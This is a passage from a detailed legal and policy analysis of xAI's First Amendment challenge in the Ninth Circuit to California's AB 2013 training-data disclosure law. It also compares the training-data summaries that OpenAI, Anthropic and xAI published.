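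The court's own cases partly answer Judge Forrest's question about where California's power ends. They exclude opinions on contested subjects and, since November, facts that are mainly about other businesses' conduct. The table applies these exclusions to the examples in xAI's brief, though no court has ruled on any of those examples.

| What a state might demand | Likely treatment in the Ninth Circuit |
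| --- | --- |
| How Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag | Probably commercial speech, but the state would struggle to show more than curiosity |
| Whether a carmaker thinks a rival's SUV is better | Strict scrutiny, because it is an opinion |
| Whether Apple's suppliers follow labor laws | Probably strict scrutiny, because it concerns third parties |
| Whether Whole Foods really sources its groceries sustainably | Probably strict scrutiny, because it concerns third parties and involves a value judgment |
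| How many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work | Unclear: a fact about the company's own operations, but with little connection to what customers buy |
| How much a clothing brand spends on electricity | Possibly allowed, given the November climate ruling |

So xAI exaggerates when it says the approach has no limit, but its electricity example helps its case. In March, the company used the example of electricity spending to show where the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might lead. Eight months later, the court let California require large companies to report emissions from the electricity they buy. Spending and emissions are different figures, but they are similar enough to make xAI's worry understandable.

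California could give Forrest a narrower answer, that a state may require facts about what went into a product people are using. That rule would cover training data, food ingredients and the country of origin of meat, but not the bankers' hours and probably not the Birkin bag. The limit would be sensible for this case, but California would not want a definition of commercial speech that covers only ingredients, because it also has disclosure laws about companies' conduct and plans, such as SB 53 on AI safety practices.

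### Is California aiming at Grok's opinions?

xAI has another route to strict scrutiny, which is to show that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint. A law does this when it favors one side of a debate, and courts hardly ever uphold such laws. xAI bases the claim on the law's exemptions and on remarks about bias in the legislative record.

The law exempts certain systems for security, aviation and national defense. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court upheld the city's billboard rules but said that a distinction based on purpose can be a disguised distinction based on content. xAI argues that California drew a similar distinction by deciding that training data for a military model is important enough to keep secret while data for a creative-writing model is not.

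As Sokhansanj says, this argument "appears weak". People who build fraud detectors and people who build aircraft software share no opinion that California could be rewarding. The exemptions depend on what a system does and who can use it, not on what its developer believes. Even a version of Grok would be exempt if xAI built it for defense purposes and offered it only to a federal agency. The exemptions might help xAI make a different argument, that the law fits its purpose badly.

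The argument about bias, which rests on the Senate analysis of the bill, is more serious. xAI reasons that a model's conclusions come from its training data, so a state that exposes the data to criticism is trying to change the model's output. It cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said states may not interfere with private speech to advance their own idea of "ideological balance". It also cites *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), where the Court relied partly on a legislature's stated purpose to find that a law targeted a viewpoint.

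According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Bernal rejected the claim mainly because he found nothing in the statute suggesting that California intended to influence xAI's outputs or censor models because of their data.

The Supreme Court's decisions in *Sorrell* and *Moody* support California more than they support xAI. The Vermont law in *Sorrell* barred drug companies from using certain data for marketing, and the state enacted it with formal findings that objected to that marketing. AB 2013 has no such findings, and it requires every developer it covers to address the same twelve topics. The Texas law in *Moody* would have made platforms carry posts they wanted to remove, whereas AB 2013 doesn't require xAI to change any of Grok's answers.

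Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says that "bias" in this context is a technical matter. A traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, for example, will predict weekends badly, which makes it statistically biased. The bill's supporters were concerned partly with this kind of bias, but also with discrimination, which is more than a technical matter.

California has also made Bernal's answer somewhat harder to give. He could attribute the "riddled with" bias remark to a labor federation, but the state now argues on appeal that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases or limitations might come from, according to Popular AI. So bias is part of California's own defense. Even so, somebody who thinks Grok is too right-wing and somebody who thinks its competitors are too left-wing could both use the same list of sources. If AB 2013 had a thirteenth topic requiring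 developers to explain how they had corrected political bias, xAI would have a much better claim, because that would look a lot like *X Corp.*

xAI is left with the possibility of indirect pressure. It says developers may drop datasets that they fear California will consider too biased. This could happen, but people are entitled to criticize a company's choice of data, and their criticism is not state censorship. The worry would become much more serious if the attorney general used the summaries to choose enforcement targets by their politics.

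### Does Zauderer cover only misleading advertising?

If the summaries are commercial speech, the panel still has to choose between the Zauderer and Central Hudson tests. xAI says Zauderer can't apply because AB 2013 has nothing to do with deceptive advertising.

The government may ban misleading advertisements, so it makes sense that it may take the milder step of requiring a correction. But it may not ban xAI from offering Grok without a training-data summary on the theory that silence is deceptive, at least not without some evidence that anyone has been deceived. xAI adds that the Supreme Court has never applied Zauderer outside misleading advertising.

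But the Ninth Circuit already rejected that limit in *CTIA*, and the xAI panel has to follow that decision. Other appeals courts agree, including the D.C. Circuit in *American Meat Institute*. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe xAI's narrower reading as a minority position.

The Supreme Court's decisions are less favorable to xAI than the company suggests. In *Moody*, the Court cited *Zauderer* for how to review laws that make platforms explain why they removed a user's post, even though those explanations don't correct any advertisement. xAI also concedes in a footnote that *Zauderer* may cover "health and safety warnings", quoting *NIFLA v. Becerra*. In the same sentence of *NIFLA*, the Court also declined to question "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products", which is how California sees the disclosures AB 2013 requires.

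In 2024 the Supreme Court passed up a chance to narrow the Zauderer test when it declined to hear tobacco companies' challenge to graphic warnings on cigarette packs. A lower court had upheld the warnings under that test. The refusal set no precedent, but it leaves the broad reading of Zauderer in place.

xAI then makes a more ambitious argument. It says the Central Hudson test is also unavailable, because the Supreme Court designed it for laws that restrict commercial speech and has never used it for laws that compel speech. Without either test, strict scrutiny would be the only one left. The Ninth Circuit has gone the other way, most clearly in *Stolfi*, where it applied Central Hudson to required reports.

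Like xAI, its opponent Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says that Central Hudson is mainly for restrictions, and that courts should apply it to required disclosures only when these don't fit Zauderer. Both sides therefore consider Bernal's choice of Central Hudson a second-best fit. *CTIA* had already removed his main reason for avoiding Zauderer.

The panel can correct the trial judge without helping xAI, because an appeals court may affirm a ruling for a reason the judge did not adopt. The panel can also avoid the question by applying Central Hudson first, as the court did in the Oregon and climate cases. That would be the cautious course if the judges think AB 2013 can pass the harder test. If they doubt it, they will have to decide whether Zauderer applies.

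### What counts as "uncontroversial"?

Few people paid much attention to the word "uncontroversial" in the *Zauderer* test until *NIFLA* in 2018. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a phone number to call. The notice was accurate, but the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services and not the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

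Companies and judges have since read this in different ways:

- The subject is controversial. On this reading, any disclosure connected to a heated public debate falls outside Zauderer. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in *CTIA*.
- The disclosure makes the speaker take sides. *CTIA* explained *NIFLA* this way, because the clinics had to promote something that they existed to oppose.
- The facts are in dispute. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking new lawsuits over cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms when people bake or fry starchy food, because scientists disagreed about the risk. It treated glyphosate similarly a year later.

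The choice between these readings matters for AB 2013. Whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books and pictures without permission is bitterly contested, and authors, artists and publishers have sued over it. If a controversial subject were enough to make a disclosure controversial, the required statement about copyrighted data would be at risk. But a developer that says its data includes copyrighted works takes no position on whether it was entitled to use them. It also isn't repeating a disputed scientific claim, since it knows better than anyone else what it used.

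xAI writes its own summary and can add whatever explanation it likes, whereas Berkeley wrote its phone notice and California wrote the notice for the clinics. If xAI thinks readers will draw the wrong conclusion from the word "copyrighted", it can say that it considers the training lawful.

Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may in practice be drawing a different line, and may be warier of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that simply describe how it works. Most of the disclosures AB 2013 requires are descriptions. A statement that a model was trained on personal information does sound somewhat like a warning, but it is plainly true or false, unlike a claim about a contested cancer risk.

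Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says that xAI dropped on appeal its argument that the disclosures are controversial or nonfactual. If so, the panel could treat the point as conceded, because the Ninth Circuit generally doesn't consider arguments that an appellant leaves out of its opening brief. The scope of Zauderer would then matter even more to xAI, since it would have few arguments left if the panel applied that test.

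### One duty under all three tests

The first of the law's twelve topics, the "sources or owners" of the datasets, shows why the choice of test matters. Suppose a developer trained a model on public web pages, a licensed news archive and its users' conversations. The developer could name these broad groups in one sentence, or it could name the archive and list the main websites. The statute doesn't make clear which answer California expects.

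A court would first decide whether naming data sources is commercial speech. xAI might argue that the disclosure concerns third parties, as Scope 3 emissions do in the climate ruling. But the developer would be reporting where it got its own materials, which is closer to reporting the energy it buys. Requiring it to explain how the news archive had treated its journalists would be much closer to requiring it to report Scope 3 emissions.

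Under **strict scrutiny**, the duty would probably fail. Helping customers compare chatbots is unlikely to be a compelling interest. In *Riley* the Court was unimpressed by a similar interest in telling donors how charities spend their money. Protecting children is a compelling interest, and source lists could serve it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites a 2023 Stanford study that found child sexual abuse images in prominent training datasets, and parents might well want to know whether a developer had used one. But California could serve that interest more narrowly by asking developers only about those datasets.

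The case is closer under the **Central Hudson test**. The court would ask whether California has a substantial interest in informing buyers, and whether naming sources directly advances it. If a developer names only broad groups of sources, buyers learn little, because most of its rivals could truthfully give the same answer. If it names the archive and the websites, buyers learn more, but so do competitors, and xAI can argue that the duty is more extensive than necessary. California would have to defend the same wording against both criticisms. A panel as willing to rely on common sense as the one in *Stolfi* would probably accept a moderate level of detail. A stricter panel might decide, as Bernal did, that it needed more evidence.

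Under **Zauderer**, the duty would probably survive. The source of a dataset is a fact, and naming it doesn't make the developer take sides in a controversy. The connection between sources and an informed choice only has to be reasonable, so even a fairly general disclosure would be enough. The duty also must not be unduly burdensome. *NIFLA* also considered a 29-word notice that unlicensed pregnancy centers had to put in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages. The Court noted that a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to surround that message with the government's statement. A page on xAI's website wouldn't drown out anything the company wants to say about Grok. xAI could still object to the cost of compiling a detailed list or to the loss of its secrets, but those objections have much less force if listing a few broad groups is enough.

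## Is California's reason strong enough, and does the law ask for too much?

California's reason for the law is probably good enough, because nobody can tell from using a chatbot whether its maker trained it on private or pirated material. But the state has little evidence that customers would use the summaries, and a few of the twelve topics seem nearly useless to them. Those weaknesses matter most under the Central Hudson test, because under Zauderer the state needs only an interest that is "more than trivial", as the Ninth Circuit put it in the Berkeley phone case.

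### Curiosity or an information gap?

California argues in its appeal brief, in a passage quoted by MLex, that the summaries help people decide whether to use a model "relative to other options on the market". Assemblymember Irwin gave a similar reason before the lawsuit, saying in 2024 that consumers could use the information to "compare competing systems and services", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026). California also claims "an important governmental interest" in transparency to the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Helping people choose is the safer justification, since Oregon won its drug-price case partly by showing that it wanted more than transparency for its own sake.

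xAI calls all of this consumer curiosity. The rule that curiosity isn't enough comes from a case about milk. Vermont required labels on dairy products from cows that had received a synthetic growth hormone. Federal regulators had found no significant difference in the milk, and Vermont didn't claim that there was one. It said only that its residents wanted to know. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the federal appeals court in New York held that this was not a sufficient interest and reversed a trial judge who had refused a preliminary injunction. The same court later confined the decision to states that offer no reason beyond curiosity.

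Vermont's shoppers had a real preference that they couldn't have satisfied by tasting the milk. So even when people want a fact and can't discover it for themselves, it also has to bear on something the state may protect, such as the buyer's health, money or bargaining position.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives economists' standard account of how missing information costs buyers money, using the example of used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth $10,000, half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer about $7,000, the average value. Owners of the good cars then refuse to sell, and buyers are left with the bad ones.

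xAI says customers care mostly about performance, which is much easier to test in a chatbot than in a used car. People can ask several models the same question and switch to a competitor that afternoon.

That is persuasive for qualities that show up in use, such as speed or writing style, but much weaker for facts about a model's history. Someone can chat with a model for a year without learning whether it was trained on medical records. A company can use a model's pictures in advertisements for just as long before a copyright owner complains.

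The Center for AI and Digital Policy and a group of AI researchers made a similar point in the Ninth Circuit. According to MLex, they listed problems that people can't reliably assess "from model outputs alone". One is a "synthetic feedback loop", in which errors build up because models train on other models' output. Another is "domain mismatch". For example, a legal model trained almost entirely on American cases may answer a question about English law fluently but wrongly.

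### The reasons outside groups added

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) argues that California has substantial interests beyond consumer choice, including public health, child safety and privacy. CAIDP adds protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because removing dangerous material from the training data is "probably the best safeguard". These interests are more important than helping people compare chatbots, but a high-level summary often does little to advance them.

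| Interest | Why training data might matter | What a summary would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Models sometimes repeat personal details from their data | Whether the data includes personal information, but not whose |
| Copyright | A business may face claims over material a model produces | Whether any data is under copyright, but not whether the developer had permission for all of it |
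| Bias | A diagnostic model may miss illness in groups its data leaves out | The types of data, but not necessarily which people they cover |
| Child sexual abuse images | A model may reproduce the likeness of real victims | The source, if the developer names it |
| Benchmark contamination | Test scores may overstate a model's ability | Usually nothing |
| Weapons | A model may have learned from dangerous material | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |

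The child-safety interest mostly supports requiring developers to name their sources, which is the duty xAI resists most. The 2023 Stanford study that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites found abuse images in LAION-5B, an open collection of links to pictures on the web. Stability AI had used parts of that collection to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Anyone who knew both facts could see that Stable Diffusion might have been trained on abuse images. A disclosure that said only "publicly available images" would not have let parents make that connection.

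Business customers give California a better argument than the general public does. An employer that screens applicants with AI could face a discrimination lawsuit, and Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On*, an article by supporters of the law, says such companies can't assess their legal risk without some transparency. Investment advisers need to know whether a model was trained on inside information. These buyers are much like Oregon's drug purchasers because they have money at stake, and many have lawyers who can read a technical document.

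On the other hand, a large customer can privately ask a developer for information and insist on an answer before signing a contract. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also points out that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to cover copyright claims against certain customers. This suggests that customers worry about copyright, but a customer with such a promise has less need for a summary.

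One of the added interests could hurt the state's case. Open Markets Institute (2026), an anti-monopoly group, says training-data disclosures can help identify market concentration. But if California argued that the law would help weaker companies catch up, it would come close to conceding xAI's complaint that the law mainly benefits xAI's competitors.

#### Can the court count reasons California didn't give?

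Under the Central Hudson test, the Ninth Circuit probably can't rely on a state interest that only outside groups (amici) have raised. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), a case about accountants who wanted to solicit clients in person, the Supreme Court said that judges may not replace "the precise interests put forward by the State" with other suppositions. The Ninth Circuit also generally declines to consider issues that only an amicus raises.

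California can defend the law with reasons other than the legislature's original motive, because in *Bolger* the Supreme Court allowed the government to defend an old restriction on mailings with newer reasons. The Senate analysis of AB 2013 mentions bias, privacy, copyright and false outputs, so California could cite these interests. It has already told the panel that the summaries help people assess bias and other limitations.

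Courts have sometimes accepted an interest that the government didn't state outright. In the case about country-of-origin labels on meat, Kavanaugh relied on the interest in supporting American farmers, even though the government's lawyers had avoided stating it directly, because he thought Congress had made that aim obvious. But xAI can fairly object if California wins a preliminary ruling on reasons the state never gave the trial judge and xAI had no chance to test with evidence. If the case goes back to Judge Bernal, California can present any interests it likes, with supporting evidence.

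### Would anybody use the summaries?

*Edenfield* also requires the state to show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them "to a material degree". Florida lost that case because it had no studies of soliciting by accountants or anecdotes from its own experience. Later decisions let states rely partly on common sense. But according to Morrison Foerster, the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling of 9 November 2026 rejected California's interest in stopping misleading green claims, for lack of evidence.

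The most relevant study is *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026). It simulated a market for AI systems and gave participants three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, participants could do the work themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons".

The researchers varied the share of lemons (low, medium or high) and what participants could see. Some saw nothing about the systems' quality, and others saw an accuracy score. A final group, which faced the highest share of lemons, saw both the accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well a system would cope with new cases.

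Without disclosure, people used AI too little when bad systems, or "lemons," were rare and too much when they were common. The accuracy score alone helped people avoid lemons, enough to offset a doubling of their number, though it helped less when lemons were most common. People who saw both scores avoided the lemons, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions, even though good systems were right 90% of the time. On average, they lost around 20% compared with delegating everything.

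These results support California's claim that hidden quality harms buyers and that even incomplete disclosure can help. They also fit xAI's claim that customers mainly need to know how well a model performs, since the accuracy score alone accounted for much of the effect. Erlei and colleagues conclude that simple disclosures people can act on may work better than complete ones.

But AB 2013 gives people descriptions, dates and quantities instead of a data-quality score, and they have to infer the quality themselves. That is much harder than comparing two numbers on a screen, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence for the law.

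Research on other online disclosures is less encouraging. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement, and most of those read very little of it. A training-data summary may be more interesting than a license agreement, but probably not enough for many ordinary customers to read it. The law would then have to rely on people who read the summaries for others, such as corporate buyers, reviewers and journalists.

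Evidence of that kind needs careful checking too. Restaurant hygiene grades are a favorite example of successful disclosure. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that Los Angeles reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20% by making restaurants display their grades. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues found that the evidence didn't support this. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, and illness fell just as much in nearby counties that hadn't changed their rules.

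The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology adds little evidence. It says training data is "increasingly critical" to how customers choose, but its main citation for this is a Google Cloud article about customizing models, where the relevant data seems to be the customer's own. It also cites Erlei and colleagues to show that information gaps exist, but doesn't discuss what their participants did. Neither source tests the claim directly by showing AB 2013 summaries to some customers but not others and comparing their choices. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap now that companies have posted summaries.

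### Could a narrower law do the same job?

California could have made developers report to a state agency. If the agency kept the reports secret, it could still look for illegal material or privacy violations, but customers would learn nothing, and informing them is the aim the state mainly relies on.

Oregon's system is a more serious alternative. Its agency publishes most of what drug manufacturers report and withholds trade secrets. A similar system for AI would give customers nearly the same facts without making xAI address the public itself. xAI could also mark information as confidential, which AB 2013 gives it no way to do. The state would need more staff than the single position it planned for enforcing AB 2013. The system would also protect free speech only modestly better, since xAI would still have to write the report, and in *NetChoice v. Bonta* the Ninth Circuit applied strict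 scrutiny to reports that only the state would have seen.

Alternatively, California could require disclosure only of personal and copyrighted data. That would remove most of the twelve topics and leave questions that a developer could often answer yes or no. But a developer that trains on a large part of the public web will almost certainly have to answer yes to both, and so will its main rivals. The narrower law would be easy to comply with but would hardly help customers tell the models apart. Tailoring arguments often run into this problem here, because the answers that burden xAI least also tend to be the least useful to customers.

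xAI prefers reports from developers or outside testers on how models perform. It already publishes some test results in its "model cards", including results on political bias. These are probably more useful to most people than a list of datasets. But a developer that volunteers results can choose flattering ones, and if California required them, it would still be compelling speech. A mandatory political-bias score would raise much harder First Amendment questions than the date when a developer collected its data.

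The company has a better point about old models. It says the law covers every model since 2022, including ones that consumers no longer regularly use. A summary can't help anyone choose a model that its maker has withdrawn, so California could exempt withdrawn models with almost no harm to its goal. But some old models remain available. xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, so anyone can still run it.

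Under strict scrutiny, one workable and less burdensome alternative could defeat the law. Under Central Hudson, the state needs only a reasonable fit, although the Supreme Court said in *Cincinnati v. Discovery Network* (1993) that numerous and obvious alternatives weigh against finding one. Oregon's arrangement and an exemption for withdrawn models are fairly obvious alternatives. But they probably would not defeat AB 2013 in the Ninth Circuit, which has just let California require companies to publish their own emissions figures instead of having the state estimate them.

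### Which topics are easiest to defend?

xAI wants an order against the whole law, but the twelve topics are not equally strong. The table runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest for California to defend.

| Topics | For California | For xAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal and aggregate consumer information | Users can't detect it, and a short answer is enough | Most large developers may give the same answer |
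| Collection period | Shows how current the model's knowledge might be | Very little |
| Copyright, purchases and licenses | Matters to businesses that use the output | A bare "yes" doesn't show how much risk there is |
| Synthetic data and cleaning | Can affect quality | Few customers will know what to conclude |
| Types of data and their purpose | Helps customers with specialized needs | General answers are obvious, and detailed ones may reveal strategy |
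| Sources or owners | Lets outsiders check for known problems | Competitors may learn more than customers do |
| Number of data points | The law allows ranges | More data doesn't always make a better model |
| Date of first use | Might help a copyright owner reconstruct events | Hard to connect with any customer's decision |

The law's date requirements look similar but are not equally useful to customers. A customer who wants advice on a recent tax change has an obvious reason to ask when the model's data ends. A customer seems unlikely to choose another model because the developer first used a dataset in May rather than March. That date might matter in a copyright lawsuit, but the parties can already demand documents from each other.

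The duty to name sources matters more to the case. Of the disclosures the law requires, this one is the most useful for several of the interests that outside groups raise and the most likely to help competitors.

### How much work would compliance be?

In its complaint, xAI called the law's burden "onerous and economically devastating". In its injunction motion, xAI said it would have to locate, collect, catalogue and summarize information about the datasets behind every model it had released since 2022, and that these costs "only increase the older the model". It cited a sworn declaration but gave no estimate in dollars or working hours.

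The claim about age is plausible in general, because engineers leave, teams rename or merge datasets, and nobody may have recorded when the company first used a particular file. But xAI began developing models in the spring of 2023, so its oldest records were less than three years old when the law took effect. By the time of the motion it had released four main versions of Grok, two of which, Grok-3 and Grok-4, came out after Governor Newsom had signed the law. For those two, xAI could have kept the necessary records as it went along.

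The company's evidence about secrecy also makes the burden look smaller. To show that it protects its trade secrets, xAI told the court that it stores datasets in secure locations, gives employees access only to the ones they need, and ends that access when a project no longer requires it. A company would struggle to do this without knowing fairly well which datasets it has and where they are. Access records wouldn't supply everything California requires, such as the number of data points, but they would be a good start.

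Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology adds that developers already publish this kind of information in model cards and that investors recently valued xAI at $250 billion. The comparison with model cards is only partly right, because xAI says its cards cover what its models produce, not what went into them. The company's wealth makes the "economically devastating" claim hard to believe, but its free-speech rights don't depend on its wealth.

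The burden of paperwork may carry little legal weight anyway. Under Zauderer, a burden is a problem mainly when it discourages or drowns out protected speech, and searching old records does neither. The burden matters more under Central Hudson, where a court can compare it with the law's benefit. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit objected to the work of gathering emissions figures from suppliers, but it was applying strict scrutiny, and it objected partly because the figures would be unreliable. Developers usually know more about their own data than a carmaker knows about its suppliers' emissions, and AB 2013 accepts ranges for the number that is hardest to produce.

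A small company that builds on somebody else's model would have a stronger complaint than xAI. The company may be unable to find out what training data the original developer used, and the statute doesn't make clear whether it has to find out. But xAI brings its First Amendment claim only on its own behalf, so it can't win by pointing to another developer's difficulties.

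## What have AI companies disclosed under the law?

Companies have disclosed very little that an informed reader couldn't have guessed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each posted a summary describing broad kinds of data, such as public web pages, material from third parties and contributions from users. None lists the particular websites or collections it used. California doesn't seem to have told any developer that its summary is inadequate.

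xAI's summary is also hard to find. According to a footnote in the brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, it is on pages 10 and 11 of the company's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. xAI (2025) wrote that document to explain how it handles significant risks, including catastrophic ones, and to comply with SB 53. A customer who wondered what Grok trained on would have little reason to open it.

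### OpenAI and xAI, topic by topic

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 270 words long and covers all the company's public systems together, so nobody could use it to choose between two OpenAI models. In Europe, the company publishes summaries for particular models, such as *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

xAI's California summary also names only broad groups, including public internet data, third-party material and data from users, as Popular AI reports. Like OpenAI, xAI has published a separate account in Europe, where the EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models fill in a standard form. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) runs to five pages. The table compares it with OpenAI's California summary, which probably flatters xAI a little. A token is a chunk of text, often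 a word or part of one.

| Topic | OpenAI, California | xAI, Europe | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers | Public internet data, licensed and other private data, a web crawler, users and contractors | Which sites, partners or collections |
| Size | "Trillions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video | How much more |
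| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright", and some is in the public domain | Licensing deals for text and images | How much copyrighted work they used without a license |
| Personal information | Some data "may include" it | Conversations with Grok, subject to opt-outs, with filters to reduce personal information | What kinds of information remain |
| Collection dates | From about 2018, and continuing | Web crawling from January 2024 to June 2026, with other datasets from "varying time periods" | When they collected any particular dataset |
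| First use | 2021 | No date | Which datasets came into use when |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, made with Grok and internal models | How much |

Most of OpenAI's answers are general. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include copyrighted material, and OpenAI's statement that they "may" doesn't quite answer that. OpenAI surely knows that its datasets include such material. In December 2025 its copyright counsel, Mark Gray, cited its contract with the Associated Press to California lawmakers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

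The 2021 date is puzzling too, because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and must have used training datasets before then. The company probably means only the systems that AB 2013 covers, which go back to 2022, but it doesn't say so.

Some of the answers are useful. A business can learn from xAI's European form that its employees' conversations with Grok may become training data unless somebody opts out. OpenAI also mentions an opt-out for its users.

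AB 2013 doesn't prescribe a format, and companies have chosen very different ones. OpenAI wrote a few short paragraphs, while the company behind QuillBot, a writing assistant, organized its page, *AI Models and Training Data*, around questions such as how much data it uses and how it acquired the data. The question format is probably easier for an ordinary customer to follow, but anyone comparing several products has to search for the matching answers.

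The first summaries may also have influenced the later ones. The law firm Goodwin wrote in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that many developers seemed to have waited for the big companies to post their summaries and would probably base their own on those. Without guidance from the attorney general, a small developer has little reason to reveal more than OpenAI did.

### Does Anthropic's summary match what people already knew?

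Johnston writes in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's summary is the longest of the three and in many ways the most detailed. It is also the easiest to check, because a copyright lawsuit had already revealed much about where the company got its books. Anthropic agreed to settle that case for $1.5 billion.

Johnston is fairly sympathetic to AI developers on copyright, calling himself "something of a fair-use apologist", and he thinks AB 2013 asks for some of the wrong things. He still concluded that Anthropic's summary met neither the law's spirit nor its minimum requirements. His main complaints were:

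- Anthropic puts the size of its data at "billions of tokens". Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so Anthropic's real figure is almost certainly in the trillions.
- For the collection period, Anthropic refers readers to the "model or system card" for each model. Johnston found no such period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's newest public model. He found no date of first use in either document.
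- Anthropic says its data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present" in what it collected, which is true of any dataset.
- In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, a process that destroyed the printed copies. The summary doesn't mention scanned books.

Johnston thinks "billions" is too low by four to six orders of magnitude. That slightly exaggerates the gap, since 15 trillion is about four orders of magnitude above one billion, but "billions" is still useless as a range.

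The missing books are a more serious omission, though Anthropic might reply that it bought them from third parties, a source the summary does mention. Johnston also objects that Anthropic left out the pirated libraries from which it downloaded books. That complaint is harder to assess because AB 2013 covers only data that a developer used to train or test a system, so it depends on whether Anthropic used those books for its released models.

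As his title suggests, Johnston also thinks Claude wrote the summary. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified all of it as AI-generated, and the published file's title still began with "DRAFT". He is probably right, but an AI-written summary could still be accurate. The authorship matters mainly because it suggests that nobody at Anthropic checked the answers very carefully.

### Could an illustrator find out whether Grok used a drawing?

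Suppose an illustrator posted a drawing on X and on her own website in 2023 and wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on it. She learns from the California summary that xAI used public internet data, which might include her drawing.

She can learn somewhat more from the European form. In it, xAI reports that its public images include "visual art works" and "social media images", and that its crawler collected data from January 2024 to June 2026. If her website was online during that period, she could search its server logs for visits from the crawler. A visit would show that xAI had fetched the page, but not that the drawing had passed the company's filters and entered the training data.

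Even if she took the website down before 2024, she couldn't rule out that xAI had used the drawing, because the company also obtained images from third parties and doesn't say when those parties collected them.

Her post on X is a better lead. In the Grok 4.5 form, xAI listed "social media posts" among its sources of text. A month later, it changed this to "X social media posts" in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* (2026). xAI says it doesn't train on X data from users who have opted out. If she never opted out, she has good reason to suspect that xAI used the drawing. Even if she did, someone else may have reposted it, and xAI could have trained on that copy.

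She can't find out much more than that, because xAI doesn't name any open image collections. If it had named one, such as LAION-5B, she could have searched that collection's list of links for her drawing.

Some developers could give her a much better answer. Bria, which makes image generators, says in its European summary that it trained Bria 3.2 only on commercially licensed images, according to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. Unless she had licensed the drawing, she could be fairly confident that Bria hadn't used it. Even a brief summary can answer her question when a developer used only a narrow source, but OpenAI and xAI collected data from so many places that their general answers rule out almost nothing.

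The illustrator would probably have to sue xAI and demand its records to get a definite answer about Grok. California could give copyright holders a right to ask developers directly whether their works are in the training data, but OpenAI opposes that. Gray told the lawmakers in December 2025 that they shouldn't require developers to answer, Bloomberg Government reported.

### How much do companies reveal overall?

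Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of compliance with AB 2013. The closest substitute is Maynard's comparison of European summaries for 11 models from nine providers, published between June 2025 and July 2026.

The European form offers three size bands for text. Six of the models were in the top band, above 10 trillion tokens, and five were in the middle band, from 1 billion to 10 trillion. The top band included Grok 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but also SmolLM3-3B, a very small open model from Hugging Face. A customer would learn almost nothing from the size band. AB 2013 also lets developers give "general ranges", without limiting how wide they can be.

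The six questions about data sources were more revealing. Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered yes to all of them: public datasets, licensed data, other private data, their own crawling, user data and synthetic data. Swiss AI said it had trained its open model, Apertus, on public datasets alone. Google answered only three of the six, so a standard form doesn't guarantee complete answers, but it makes gaps much easier to see than California's free-form summaries do.

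Maynard notes that 38 organizations of creators and rightsholders have also complained about the European system, saying it doesn't give them enough information to exercise their rights. The European Commission describes its disclosure form as a "common minimal baseline".

In December 2025, just before AB 2013 took effect, Alexander Wan and colleagues published *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although tougher indicators and the addition of new companies probably explain part of the fall. Training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about.

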